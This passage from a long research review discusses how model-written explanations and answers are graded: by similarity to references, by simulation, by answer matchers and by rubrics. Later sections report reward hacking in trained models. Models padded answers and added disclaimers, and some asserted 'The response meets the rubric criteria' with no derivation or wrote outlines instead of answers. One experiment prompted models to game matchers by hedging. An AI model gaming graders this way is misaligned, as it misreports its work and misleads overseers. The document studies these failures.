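Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored the same descriptions by similarity and by simulation in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to describe its own features by inserting a feature's direction into the input in place of a word and training the model to output that feature's label from Neuronpedia, a public database. They call these labels "gold", but a language model wrote them after seeing texts in which the feature was active.

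GPT-4.1-mini produced the similarity score by rating how close each description was to the gold label on a five-point scale, without using embeddings. The simulator scored the same descriptions without using the gold label. The table shows both scores, multiplied by 100, for 1,550 features held out of training. The nearest-neighbour baseline copies the label of the most similar training feature. SelfIE prompts an untrained copy of the model to explain what the inserted feature means.

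| Source of the description | Similarity to gold label | Simulator score |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label | 100 | 43.3 |
| Trained model | 76.2 | 45.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | 58.5 | 33.7 |
| SelfIE | 40.1 | 36.4 |

The gold labels score 100 on similarity by definition. The trained model's descriptions score 24 points lower, but they predict the activations as well as the labels do, or slightly better. A likely reason the model could improve on the labels it learned from is that many of their mistakes follow no pattern, so training on thousands of labels teaches it what the good ones have in common.

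Li and colleagues also examined 100 of the trained model's descriptions that had received a similarity of zero. They attributed 43.5% of the cases to poor gold labels and 11% to the judge. Another 18% involved features that are active too rarely to describe well, and about 27% were real mistakes by the trained model. In one case, a feature responds to phrases such as "rather than". The trained model correctly described comparisons and contrasts, but its description scored zero because the gold label refers to computational and algorithmic terms.

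These percentages apply only to the lowest-scoring descriptions, so poor labels are probably less common overall. The analysis also couldn't find cases where the trained model repeated a wrong gold label, because those descriptions would have received the top score.

Of the two baselines, the nearest neighbour scores 18 points higher on similarity, but SelfIE scores 2.7 points higher on the simulator. Style is one plausible reason for the difference. The nearest neighbour copies a label from the same database as the reference, so it probably shares the reference's phrasing and level of detail even when it describes the wrong thing, while SelfIE writes in its own style.

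The swap is less clear than it looks, however, because Li and colleagues tried five settings of SelfIE for each feature and reported the best result, which could account for its lead of 2.7 points. SelfIE also beat the nearest neighbour by 4.4 and 2.5 points on two other kinds of internal vector, but those results also came from the best of five settings.

No gold labels exist for those other vectors, so only the simulator could score them. When Li and colleagues trained a different model, Qwen3-8B, to describe Llama's features, its descriptions scored 70.3 on similarity, not far below Llama's 76.2. But on Llama's complete activations at a given word piece, Qwen3-8B's simulator score was 21.1, far below Llama's 49.7.

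The simulator is imperfect, so even an ideal description would score below 100, and nobody knows how far below. This makes it hard to judge how good a score of 45 is. Li and colleagues also trained their simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so it may predict better from descriptions in that style. This may have lowered SelfIE's score, but it can't explain why the gold labels themselves came second.

### Longer descriptions

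A longer description should score higher on a functional test only if the extra words improve the predictions. Zhang and Wang (2026) varied description length directly in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, using a ranking test. A language model reads the description and three texts, one with low, one with medium and one with high activation, and puts the texts in order of activation. The score is the share of questions with a completely correct order, and random guessing would score 17%.

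The ranking avoids a problem with simpler tests that check only whether a feature is active. Some features are active on about one word piece in 10,000. A random sample of test texts may contain no active cases, so a program that always answers "not active" could get every answer right regardless of the description.

Zhang and Wang asked for descriptions of up to 15, 30 or 60 words for 2,240 features from 28 autoencoders.

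| Length requested | Average length written | Fully correct rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 15 words | 23.0 words | 57.3% |
| 30 words | 29.3 words | 58.9% |
| 60 words | 35.5 words | 60.2% |

About 12 extra words raised accuracy by 2.9 points. The language model in this test uses the description to order texts and doesn't grade it, so the gain can't come from a grader's preference for longer descriptions. The extra words probably contained some useful information.

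They may also have contained lucky guesses. Suppose a writer considers adding a second thing that the feature might respond to, and that this guess is right with probability p. If it is right, it corrects a share h of the rankings. If it is wrong, it spoils a share c of them. Adding it raises the expected score when

p · h > (1 − p) · c, or p > c/(c + h).

A wrong guess in a description lowers the score only when the thing it names appears in the test texts, so the expected loss can be very small. In an invented example where a right guess adds 0.30 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.02 on average, including the guess raises the expected score if it has more than about a 6% chance of being right. Functional tests therefore don't reward empty words, but they can still reward a list of possibilities. Zhang and Wang changed length and content together, so their experiment can't separate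 the effect of useful detail from the effect of this kind of hedging.

They checked their ranking test on 80 artificial features whose correct descriptions they knew in advance. They compared each correct description with one that named the same triggers but reversed which of two gave the higher activation. The ranking test scored the correct description higher for all 80 features. A test that predicts activations in steps did so for 67, and three tests based on yes-or-no answers did so for at most 22. Two of those three scored the wrong description higher more often than the right one. The check suits the ranking test because it concerns the distinction that yes-or-no tests don't measure.

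### How much the scores depend on the set-up

A functional test has many settings, and changing them can move the scores a good deal. In a July 2026 study, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, examined four tests of feature descriptions:

- **Simulation:** a language model predicts activations, as above.
- **Detection:** it decides whether the feature is active in each text.
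- **Fuzzing:** it sees texts with some words marked and decides whether the marks fit the description.
- **Purity:** it picks out the texts that fit the description, and the score is high if those texts have the highest activations.

They changed one part of the set-up at a time and measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. Reliability is 1 if each feature keeps the same score throughout, and around 0 if a feature's score under one set-up does not help predict its score under another. Each cell below gives the result for the small model Pythia-160M, then for the larger Apertus-8B.

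| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random choice of example texts | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model that wrote the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

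The last row is the most relevant to vocabulary. Gemini Flash rewrote each description three times with the same meaning. Simulation and detection scores stayed largely the same, but fuzzing scores did not, so fuzzing evidently responds to wording as well as meaning. These figures may be too favourable because Gemini Flash also did the scoring, and a model may interpret its own paraphrases unusually well. The paraphrases don't test padding, since they were meant to add nothing.

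The second row is the most worrying. For each random draw, the program chose ten of the 100 texts with the highest activations and wrote a new description from them. Under simulation and purity, a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on another. Reliability can also be low because the features differ little from one another, but either way, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as expected by chance.

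Averages were more stable. Across four collections of texts, the mean detection score for Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688, although the mean simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705. An effect the size of Zhang and Wang's gain from length can therefore be visible within a single set-up, but differences between two papers' set-ups could easily hide it.

Zhang and Wang's results also depended on the models used. Their main finding is that the features with the largest share of the total activation have less accurate descriptions than the rest. They repeated the test on six autoencoders, using two models to write the descriptions and two to do the ranking. The gap appeared in all four combinations but ranged from 3 to 19 points.

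Van der Ben and colleagues found that comparing the descriptions themselves doesn't work for checking stability, although it would take less compute. The cosine similarity and BERTScore between different descriptions of a feature stayed high even when the functional scores changed substantially. This is unsurprising, because BERTScore and the E5-family embedding model they used both tend to give high scores even to arbitrary pairs of sentences. The researchers recommend repeating the functional test with several random draws and reporting how much the scores change.

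### Explanations that state an outcome

Some explanations need no simulator because they are already predictions. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, a model processes a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" while a program replaces part of its internal state with the state from "Rome is the capital of". The explanation has to state whether the model's answer will change, and to what. The reference answer is the result of the experiment, so a longer explanation or more varied wording doesn't raise the score.

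Qwen3-8B's predictions were fully correct 5% of the time before training and 64% after. When Li and colleagues trained it without giving it the inserted state, it still reached 59.9%. Most of its success therefore came from the sentence and the position of the change, not from the internal state it was supposed to explain.

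## Language models that check for a match

When an explanation makes no prediction that a program can test, the grader still has to compare texts. Unlike an embedding model, a matcher processes both texts and the question together, so its attention layers can relate words in one text to words in another. In the seasons example, it can relate "oval" in the orbit answer to "tilted" in the reference answer and treat them as competing causes, even though most of the other words match.

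Reading the question also helps a language model recognize a correct answer written as a full sentence. *Exploring Cross-Scenario Generality of Agentic Memory Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the reference answer is "Sweden". The response "Sweden" has a word-overlap F1 of 1.00, while "The country is Sweden" has 0.40, because only one of its four words matches. Changing the prompt raised the same model's average F1 on one benchmark from 18.7 to 52.9 points, purely by making its answers shorter. Length lowers the score here and raises it elsewhere, in both cases without good reason.

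In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring*, Zhao and Li (2026) tested how well language models detect contradictions. Three models gave each of 996 school science answers five marks from 0 to 4, using the question and a reference answer. One mark was for avoiding contradictions, so the method is partly a rubric. The table shows the average mark for each of the dataset's official categories.

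| Official category | Average mark |
|---|---|
| Correct | 3.08 |
| Partly correct, incomplete | 2.48 |
| Irrelevant | 1.57 |
| Contradictory | 1.27 |
| Not about science | 0.72 |

The language models gave contradictory answers lower scores than irrelevant ones. A similarity score would probably reverse that order, since a contradiction tends to share most of its words with the statement it denies. A random correct answer outscored a random incorrect one 87% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. That figure was 59% when answers were scored by length, 71% with a cosine based on word counts, and 76% with a combination of such measures. Zhao and Li did not test a neural embedding model. The language models still made many mistakes. With a pass mark of 3, GPT accepted 77 of the 746 incorrect answers and rejected 77 of the 250 correct ones.

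### Three tactics, four matchers

The students were not trying to fool a matcher. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, had two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5-7B, try to do so. The questions came from MMLU-Pro (3,367 questions) and GPQA Diamond (198), two multiple-choice benchmarks from which they removed the options. Each model first answered every question in three or four concise sentences, then answered again with prompts for three tactics:

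- Padding: write 10 to 15 sentences.
- Several answers: when unsure, stay vague and include more than one answer.
- Conflicting answers: put the most correct option near the start and the most incorrect one near the end, and present both as valid.

Four small matchers graded the results: GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-2-2B. They were prompted to judge only whether the response agreed with the reference answer. They graded everything once with a yes or no, and once on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

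Nearly all the tactics lowered the average score. Khatore and colleagues name one exception, Gemma-2-2B on GPQA, and conclude that matchers are generally robust to simple manipulation of the text. Gemma was a poor grader even without manipulation. It gave much higher scores than the other matchers and passed every answer on some sets of questions. Its small size alone does not explain this, because Chandak and colleagues found that a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters agreed almost perfectly with a rule-based checker in mathematics.

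The detailed results below are for the several-answers tactic on GPQA. Each success rate is a range over four sets of answers (two models, each answering quantitative and qualitative questions). Score changes are averages over the same four sets, in standard deviations.

| Matcher | Success rate, yes/no | Success rate, graded | Change in score, yes/no | Change in score, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
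| Qwen3-4B | 2.8–9.4% | 17.4–47.5% | −0.16 | −0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.1–3.8% | 32.6–48.9% | −0.26 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.8–6.5% | 20.7–34.9% | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0–7.6% | 13.0–28.3% | +0.08 | −0.20 |

A few more exceptions don't show up in the averages. Qwen3-4B's yes-or-no scores rose slightly in two of the four sets, and graded scores for Qwen2.5-7B's answers rose in seven of eight comparisons. Most of these rises could be due to chance. With about 100 questions in a set, a difference has to reach roughly 0.27 standard deviations to be significant under the test that Khatore and colleagues used, and only one rise, 0.30 from Gemma, was that large.

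### Yes-or-no and graded verdicts

The tactic succeeded in 0% to 9.4% of cases with yes-or-no verdicts and in 13% to 48.9% with graded ones. Khatore and colleagues take this as evidence that yes-or-no verdicts are more robust, but the two rates define success differently. With yes-or-no verdicts, the tactic succeeds only if an answer goes from fail to pass, which is impossible if the plain answer had already passed. On the graded scale, any rise counts, even from 0.6 to 0.7.

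Such a success can mean little, even where the graded rate is highest, at 48.9%. GPT-4.1 mini gave 45 of Qwen2.5-7B's 92 quantitative answers a higher score after the tactic, but the average score rose by only 0.06 standard deviations because lower scores on other answers cancelled nearly all the gains. If two sets of answers were equally good and no pair tied, one would beat the other half the time by chance. Comparing a second set of plain answers with the first would have shown how many "successes" occur without any tactic.

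Success rates can also make a bad matcher look good. A matcher that passes every answer has a success rate of zero, because there are no rejected answers to turn into passes.

The change in average score is a fairer comparison. Over all 16 combinations, it is −0.14 for both kinds of verdict. Without Gemma, it is −0.22 for yes-or-no verdicts and −0.12 for graded ones. The contrast is clearest for answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the weaker of the two models. With the same three matchers, its yes-or-no scores fell by 0.12 on average, while its graded scores rose by 0.11. Vague answers do seem to get some partial credit on a graded scale, but the effect is much smaller than it appears from the success rates.

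The choice of scale may be part of the problem. A scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 has eleven levels, the same number as a 0–10 scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that language models agreed least with people on a 0–10 scale and most on a 0–5 scale. Dropping grades altogether would work poorly for explanations, because they are often partly right, like the rambling answer about the seasons.

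### Worse answers or better graders?

A lower score shows that a matcher resisted a tactic only if the answer was otherwise as good as before, and in this experiment it often wasn't. The prompt asking for several answers told the model that it need not be accurate. In the example Khatore and colleagues print, the question is how the wavelengths emitted by a lithium ion compare with those of hydrogen. The plain answer says they are one-ninth as long. The "strategic" answer doesn't offer several answers. It says the wavelengths are shorter, often by a factor related to the square of the atomic number, but never gives the factor, so a human examiner would probably mark it down too.

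The pattern of losses fits this explanation. Scores for GPT-4.1 mini's answers to quantitative questions fell by 0.34 to 0.79 standard deviations, and no other set of answers had a significant fall. Vagueness lowers scores most when the reference answer is a number and the model would otherwise have got it right. It does less harm to answers that would have been wrong anyway, which may be why Qwen2.5-7B's scores hardly changed.

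The other two tactics have similar problems. For the padded answers, the model wrote new responses three or four times as long rather than adding words to the plain ones, which gave it more room both to make errors and to work out the solution. For the conflicting answers, the model saw the multiple-choice options but had to pick the "most correct" one itself, so the response may not have contained the correct answer. Without human grades for the manipulated answers, nobody can tell how many of the lower scores were deserved.

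The tactics were also weak. Every question got the same fixed prompts, and Khatore and colleagues list optimised attacks as a next step. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that graders of this kind sometimes approved responses with almost no content, even when they had a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of graders used in training and found that language models lean towards accepting. They add that tests on a fixed set of outputs may understate the errors that training will uncover, though nobody has measured this directly. As an easy safeguard, Chandak and colleagues suggest that benchmarks also report multiple-choice results, so that a model that does well only with the matcher would look suspicious.

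### Padding with the content held fixed

In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) isolated the grader by appending text to 545 student answers about handling difficult situations at work or in a team. Their company's scoring system uses language models to pick out relevant features of an answer and a regression to turn them into a score from 1 to 5.

| Text added | Average length | Average score | Change in standard deviations |
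|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 words | 3.11 | – |
| A copy of the whole answer | 107 words | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| A sentence naming the skill being tested | 62 words | 3.09 | −0.01 |
| A summary of the situation | 96 words | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| A stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 66 words | 3.28 | 0.16 |

Making the answers 77% longer with a summary of the situation had no effect on the score. Repetition lowered it, although in a previous study repetition raised the scores from an older system by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Only the stock phrase raised the score. The phrase arguably adds content because it describes a sensible way to behave, but a student could memorise it and attach it to any answer. Varied, relevant-sounding wording seems more likely than length alone to inflate this system's scores.

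This is stronger evidence about padding than the matcher experiment, but it concerns a different kind of grader. The system had no reference answer, people wrote the texts, and the researchers were testing their own employer's product. The result also does not extend to every language model that grades. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), models chose between an answer and a version expanded with filler. Three of them favoured the longer version, with biases of 0.24 to 0.44 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Length may influence a grader more when it compares two texts side by side than when it scores one at a time.

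### Rules for surplus content

A matcher's prompt can also include a rule for responses that give several answers. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised the grading rules for a benchmark of 1,000 short factual questions. If a response mentions several candidates, the grader judges only the one given as the final answer. If there is no final answer, the response counts as "not attempted", the same as "I don't know".

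The benchmark's main score is the harmonic mean of two shares, the correct answers out of all questions and the correct answers out of those attempted. With C correct answers, N questions and A attempts, this comes to

2C/(N + A).

The formula has the same form as F1 in the toy model, so a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, scored 55.6 out of 100, so a guess with more than a 28% chance of being right would raise its expected score. The rule removes the reward for listing guesses, but a confident single guess can still raise the score. Haas and colleagues don't report how reliably the grader follows the rule.

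Such a rule is harder to apply to explanations because they can legitimately contain several points. "Drought and high taxes both contributed" is one answer with two parts, whereas "it was drought or high taxes" is a hedge. The scorer for critiques handled multiple points by matching arguments one at a time, which made the procedure much longer.

The same revised prompt includes an instruction to ignore extra information unless it contradicts the reference answer, so harmless padding doesn't affect the grade. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) describes a stricter matcher, used as a training reward for models that answer questions about images. It checks the complete response and rejects it if any additional claim is false, even if the main answer is right. This makes guessing risky but still doesn't penalize true, irrelevant sentences. Applying the rule also requires determining which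 additional claims are false, and a short reference answer usually doesn't contain enough information for that.

### When the matcher relies on its own knowledge

Models that check for a match use their own knowledge, sometimes against instructions. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade by the reference provided. Half the responses agreed with the reference, so always giving the same verdict would be right 50% of the time. On science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-4o and the other models erred mainly by rejecting responses that agreed with the wrong reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any dataset. Reasoning before the verdict also helped, raising Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the same science questions from 49.3%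 to 85.2%.

*Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) found the opposite tendency in a different task, checking the values that a model passes to a software tool. When the researchers changed the reference to a wrong value, four judges' acceptance rates for correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two benchmarks. The findings are compatible if a model relies on its own knowledge when it has a firm belief and follows the reference when it doesn't. General science is widely known, but the right value for a particular tool call depends on the details of the task.

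When grading an explanation, a matcher could use knowledge of the subject to catch a false statement that the reference answer doesn't mention, or to accept a correct point that the reference leaves out. But the score then no longer measures only agreement with the reference, and it may change with a different matcher.

### Longer texts

Most of these tests used reference answers of a few words, while an ideal explanation may run to a paragraph or more. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on long texts, with graded texts averaging about 9,250 word pieces. It compares experts' verdicts with those of language models, with and without reference material such as a correct answer or an expert's report. The table averages the results over eight judges (seven models, one tested both with and without reasoning).

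| What the judge assessed | Accuracy without reference | Accuracy with reference |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a long analysis reached the right final answer | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Research reports as plain text | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Research reports in their original layout | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Content of scientific surveys | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Insight in clinical reviews | 0.52 | 0.50 |

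A reference helped greatly when the judge had only to check a final answer. It helped much less, or not at all, when the judge had to assess the whole text, which is closer to grading an explanation. (Accuracy can fall below 0.5 because the judge also had to identify ties, and failures such as overlong inputs counted as errors.)

Chen and colleagues did not pad the texts, so the table doesn't show whether length inflated any scores. One of their cases suggests that length can do so. A user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response was about 12,000 word pieces long. It covered software syntax and other general topics at length and addressed the actual problem in a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, and the human score was 5.87.

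## Rubrics in place of one ideal answer

A grader who gives a long explanation a single verdict has to weigh everything at once. A rubric breaks the ideal answer into separate criteria, and the grader marks each one yes or no. The score is usually the share of criteria met, often with more weight on the important ones.

Here are four invented criteria for the question about the seasons, with the verdicts a strict grader would give.

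| Criterion | Slant answer | Rambling answer | Orbit answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the tilt of the Earth's axis as the reason | Yes | No | No |
| States that north and south get their extra sunlight at different times | Yes | No | No |
| Mentions steeper light or longer days | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives no false cause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | 3/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |

An expert would rank the answers in the same order, whereas counting shared words reversed it. Word choice matters little because "at a slant" meets the first criterion as well as "tilted" would. Repetition doesn't raise the score because each criterion is counted only once, and the rambling answer's remarks about tides and clouds meet no criterion.

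Those remarks don't lower its score either. Extra text can only help an answer meet the first three criteria, so together they work like recall. It can lose points only on the fourth. The scores also depend on the grader being strict. A lenient grader might accept "the Earth's axis is tilted and this matters" as a reason, which would give the rambling answer the same score as the slant answer.

### A general rubric for explanations

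The criteria above suit only one question. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric meant for explanations of any kind. Seven people and six language models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, logical fallacies, reading passages and the level of student essays, and explained each choice. The dataset, CUBE, has 26,420 explanations, 24,000 of them by models.

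The rubric sorts explanations into three types, each of which includes the one before:

- A commentary states a choice and gives a reason. It should be grammatical, well worded, cohesive (linked by words such as "because"), concise, appropriate and coherent.
- A justification adds evidence, which should be plausible.
- An argument adds emotional appeals or qualifiers such as "undeniably", and should make the writer's stance clear.

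Each judgment is yes or no, and an explanation that fails any of the six qualities of a commentary counts as bad.

Two experts and GPT-4o rated 920 of the explanations, and GPT-4o alone rated another 4,140. The rest have no ratings. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the individual criteria, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.84 on type and 0.86 on the criteria.

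These figures make agreement look better than it was. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues devised the measure, and it gives partial credit when two raters choose neighbouring types. The model Command R+ labelled 894 of the 920 explanations as justifications and still scored 0.83 and 0.87. The experts also disagreed more than 0.86 suggests. One labelled 221 explanations as arguments and the other 422, so they chose the same type for at most 78% of the explanations. On a second measure, which penalises a grader for choosing one type nearly every time, GPT-4o scored highest of the six models, with only 0.476.

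Bad explanations were rare, and most were commentaries. About 97% of the bad commentaries from open models and 99% of those from closed models lacked conciseness, while word choice and cohesion were seldom the problem. Bad explanations written by people mostly lacked coherence.

The rubric counts an answer as concise if it has no redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary sentences. Repeating details from the question counts as redundant, and models did this despite an instruction in their prompt not to. On ELI5, repeating the question scored higher on ROUGE-L than real systems' answers did, so the rubric penalises something that a similarity score can reward.

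But it doesn't test whether an explanation is true. Graders were told to ignore whether the chosen answer was right, and the evidence only has to be plausible, so a fluent, wrong explanation like the orbit answer could score well.

### Longer answers and broader answers

Rubrics written for a particular question can check for facts, but a longer answer has more room to include them. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested this by asking two models for concise, default or detailed responses to 406 clinical scenarios. The median response grew from 506 to 1,905 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 824 to 2,519 for Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose with length. The detailed prompt changed the content as well as the length, so some or all of the rise may reflect better answers.

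In Lin's exam experiment, by contrast, one model family wrote more than twice as much as another but scored no higher. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026), a benchmark for image captions, found that length correlated only weakly with score (−0.08 for one model and 0.17 for another).

The results are compatible if rubrics reward coverage, because asking for more detail usually adds new content, while a wordy style may add only words. A model trained on a rubric can learn over many attempts which additions raise its score.

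### The training grader and a stronger panel

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, each with its own weighted rubric. One language model graded the answers during training. Afterwards, a panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers, so any gap between the two scores came from the graders.

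The researchers compared a weak training grader with a strong one. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria the training grader had just begun to accept were rejected by all three panel members.

| Training grader | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | New credits the whole panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
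| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak grader, the training score kept rising after the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450.

The panel is an imperfect standard. On a separate set of answers that experts had graded, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with the experts, not far above GPT-4o-mini's 75 to 76. But the same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a medical test with criteria written by doctors. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, while the one trained with the strong grader finished at 0.316.

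The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases, the grader gave credit when the answer met only part of a criterion that required several things. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, or for a claim without the required reason, as in the lenient reading of the rambling answer. In the other 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the exact one. The strong grader made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions, but only about a seventh as many.

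### Coverage at the expense of accuracy

Better grading did not solve the whole problem. For medicine, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel's models compare answers from before and after training with the strong grader. The panel chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. The next table gives the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

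| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, probably because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Another 8.6% was on criteria that require the absence of errors or other faults. After training, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, but slightly fewer of the absence criteria than before. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Disclaimers are easy to add because the same sentence can be used in many answers.

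For a given question, answers that met more of the presence criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). But the share of claims that were false hardly varied with the number of criteria met (−0.01). These answers seem to have contained more false claims because they made more claims overall.

The panel's preference for the original model is weaker evidence than it appears, because the prompt without the rubric was not neutral. It included an instruction to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. No people compared the answers. On HealthBench questions, where answers became only 1.7 times as long, the overall rating fell by just 0.24. Still, conciseness and relevance fell so much that it is hard to regard the longer answers as simply more complete.

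### Responses that claim to meet the rubric

A model can also earn credit with almost no content. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a baseline model in two stages. The model first learned to imitate science answers from a larger model, which had seen each question's rubric and been told to maximise the score. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B grading each response against the rubric.

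After 600 steps, 75.2% of the responses contained phrases about the rubric or about their own correctness, length or structure. In one case, the model was asked to derive a formula in statistical physics. It wrote that the derivation was included and ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria." The response got full marks, although the printed excerpt contains no derivation. A differently trained model wrote out formulas for the same question and got 0.65.

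To find out how much credit such claims had earned, the researchers regraded the 3,082 responses in a sample of 4,096 that contained these phrases. They used the same grader with a new prompt, which told it to give no credit for claims of correctness alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it accepted. A program then cancelled the credit if the quotation was missing or was only a heading or a request for an answer.

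| Stage of grading | Average score, all 4,096 responses |
|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.830 |
| New prompt | 0.422 |
| New prompt and check of the quotations | 0.404 |

Because the other responses kept their scores, the regraded ones must have lost 0.57 on average. About 96% of the fall came from the new prompt and very little from the program's check. The prompt introduced the warning and the demand for quotations together, so the experiment can't show which of them lowered the scores. A grader that has to find a supporting passage may detect when there isn't one, but the warning alone might have been enough.

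Wang and colleagues changed the grading only after training, so it is unknown whether a model trained under the new rules would find another way to gain credit. A second run suggests it might. In that run, the larger model was no longer told to maximise the score, and the trained model produced outlines instead of answers. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmenting, it wrote instructions such as "Discuss the performance implications" and scored 30 out of 30. By step 896, a rule for detecting outlines flagged 42.6% of the responses, and regrading lowered the average from 0.677 to 0.362.

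A different first stage largely avoided the problem. The model wrote its own answers and was trained to match the probabilities that the larger model, which could see the rubric, assigned to each next word piece. After reinforcement learning, only 1.7% of these responses contained the telltale phrases, and regrading lowered the average from 0.894 to 0.889. Wang and colleagues suggest that the baseline had learned the claims from complete answers written to score well, and that reinforcement learning then strengthened the tendency to make them.

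The baseline may not collapse in every run. In the study's main comparison on science questions, GPT-4o-mini graded all the answers under similarly strict rules. The baseline scored 0.68 and 0.82 for two model sizes, and the alternative scored 0.74 and 0.83.

### Points for adding and penalties for errors

Requiring graders to quote the answer helps prevent unsupported claims, but a grader can quote a false or irrelevant sentence as easily as a useful one. Quotation also suits criteria that require something to be present, but no single line can prove that an answer contains no errors.

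Penalties can discourage guessing, up to a point. Suppose that adding a statement has probability p of meeting an unmet criterion worth w points, and probability q of breaking a criterion worth v points, such as "gives no false cause". Adding it raises the expected score when

p · w > q · v.

If a statement can't break any criterion, adding it raises the expected score whenever it has some chance of a match, as under recall. If a match earns w = 10 points and the statement has a q = 0.2 chance of breaking a criterion that deducts v = 5 points, it needs more than a 10% chance of matching to raise the expected score. But after the first error, further false causes don't lower the score, because the answer can lose those five points only once.

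A criterion for conciseness has the same weakness if its points are simply added to the total, because a model can lose those points and gain more by covering more. The rule in *Rubrik's Cube* prevents this by rating any explanation that isn't concise as bad, regardless of its other qualities. But one mistake by the grader can then cause a good explanation to be rated bad. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues did not test the rule as a training reward.

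Rubric rewards don't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a study of models that answer health questions, the average answer shrank from 683 word pieces to 364 after training with the study's own rubrics, and was 425 after training with human-written ones. *Health-SCORE* warns that a model can write shorter answers and still take shortcuts.

Gaps in a rubric may be easier to close before training. If a rubric's only criterion is that the answer names the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write answers that meet every criterion but have a serious flaw, confirm the flaw, and revise the rubric so that those answers lose marks. The method can fix only the gaps that the model finds. After up to seven rounds, the rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1%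 of the time, averaged over nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) instead change the reward during training. Several of them work at Scale AI, as Mahmoud and colleagues do. They observed a similar divergence. On medical questions, the gap between the training grader's scores and a stronger grader's grew from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the answers from late in training all reached the length limit and consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

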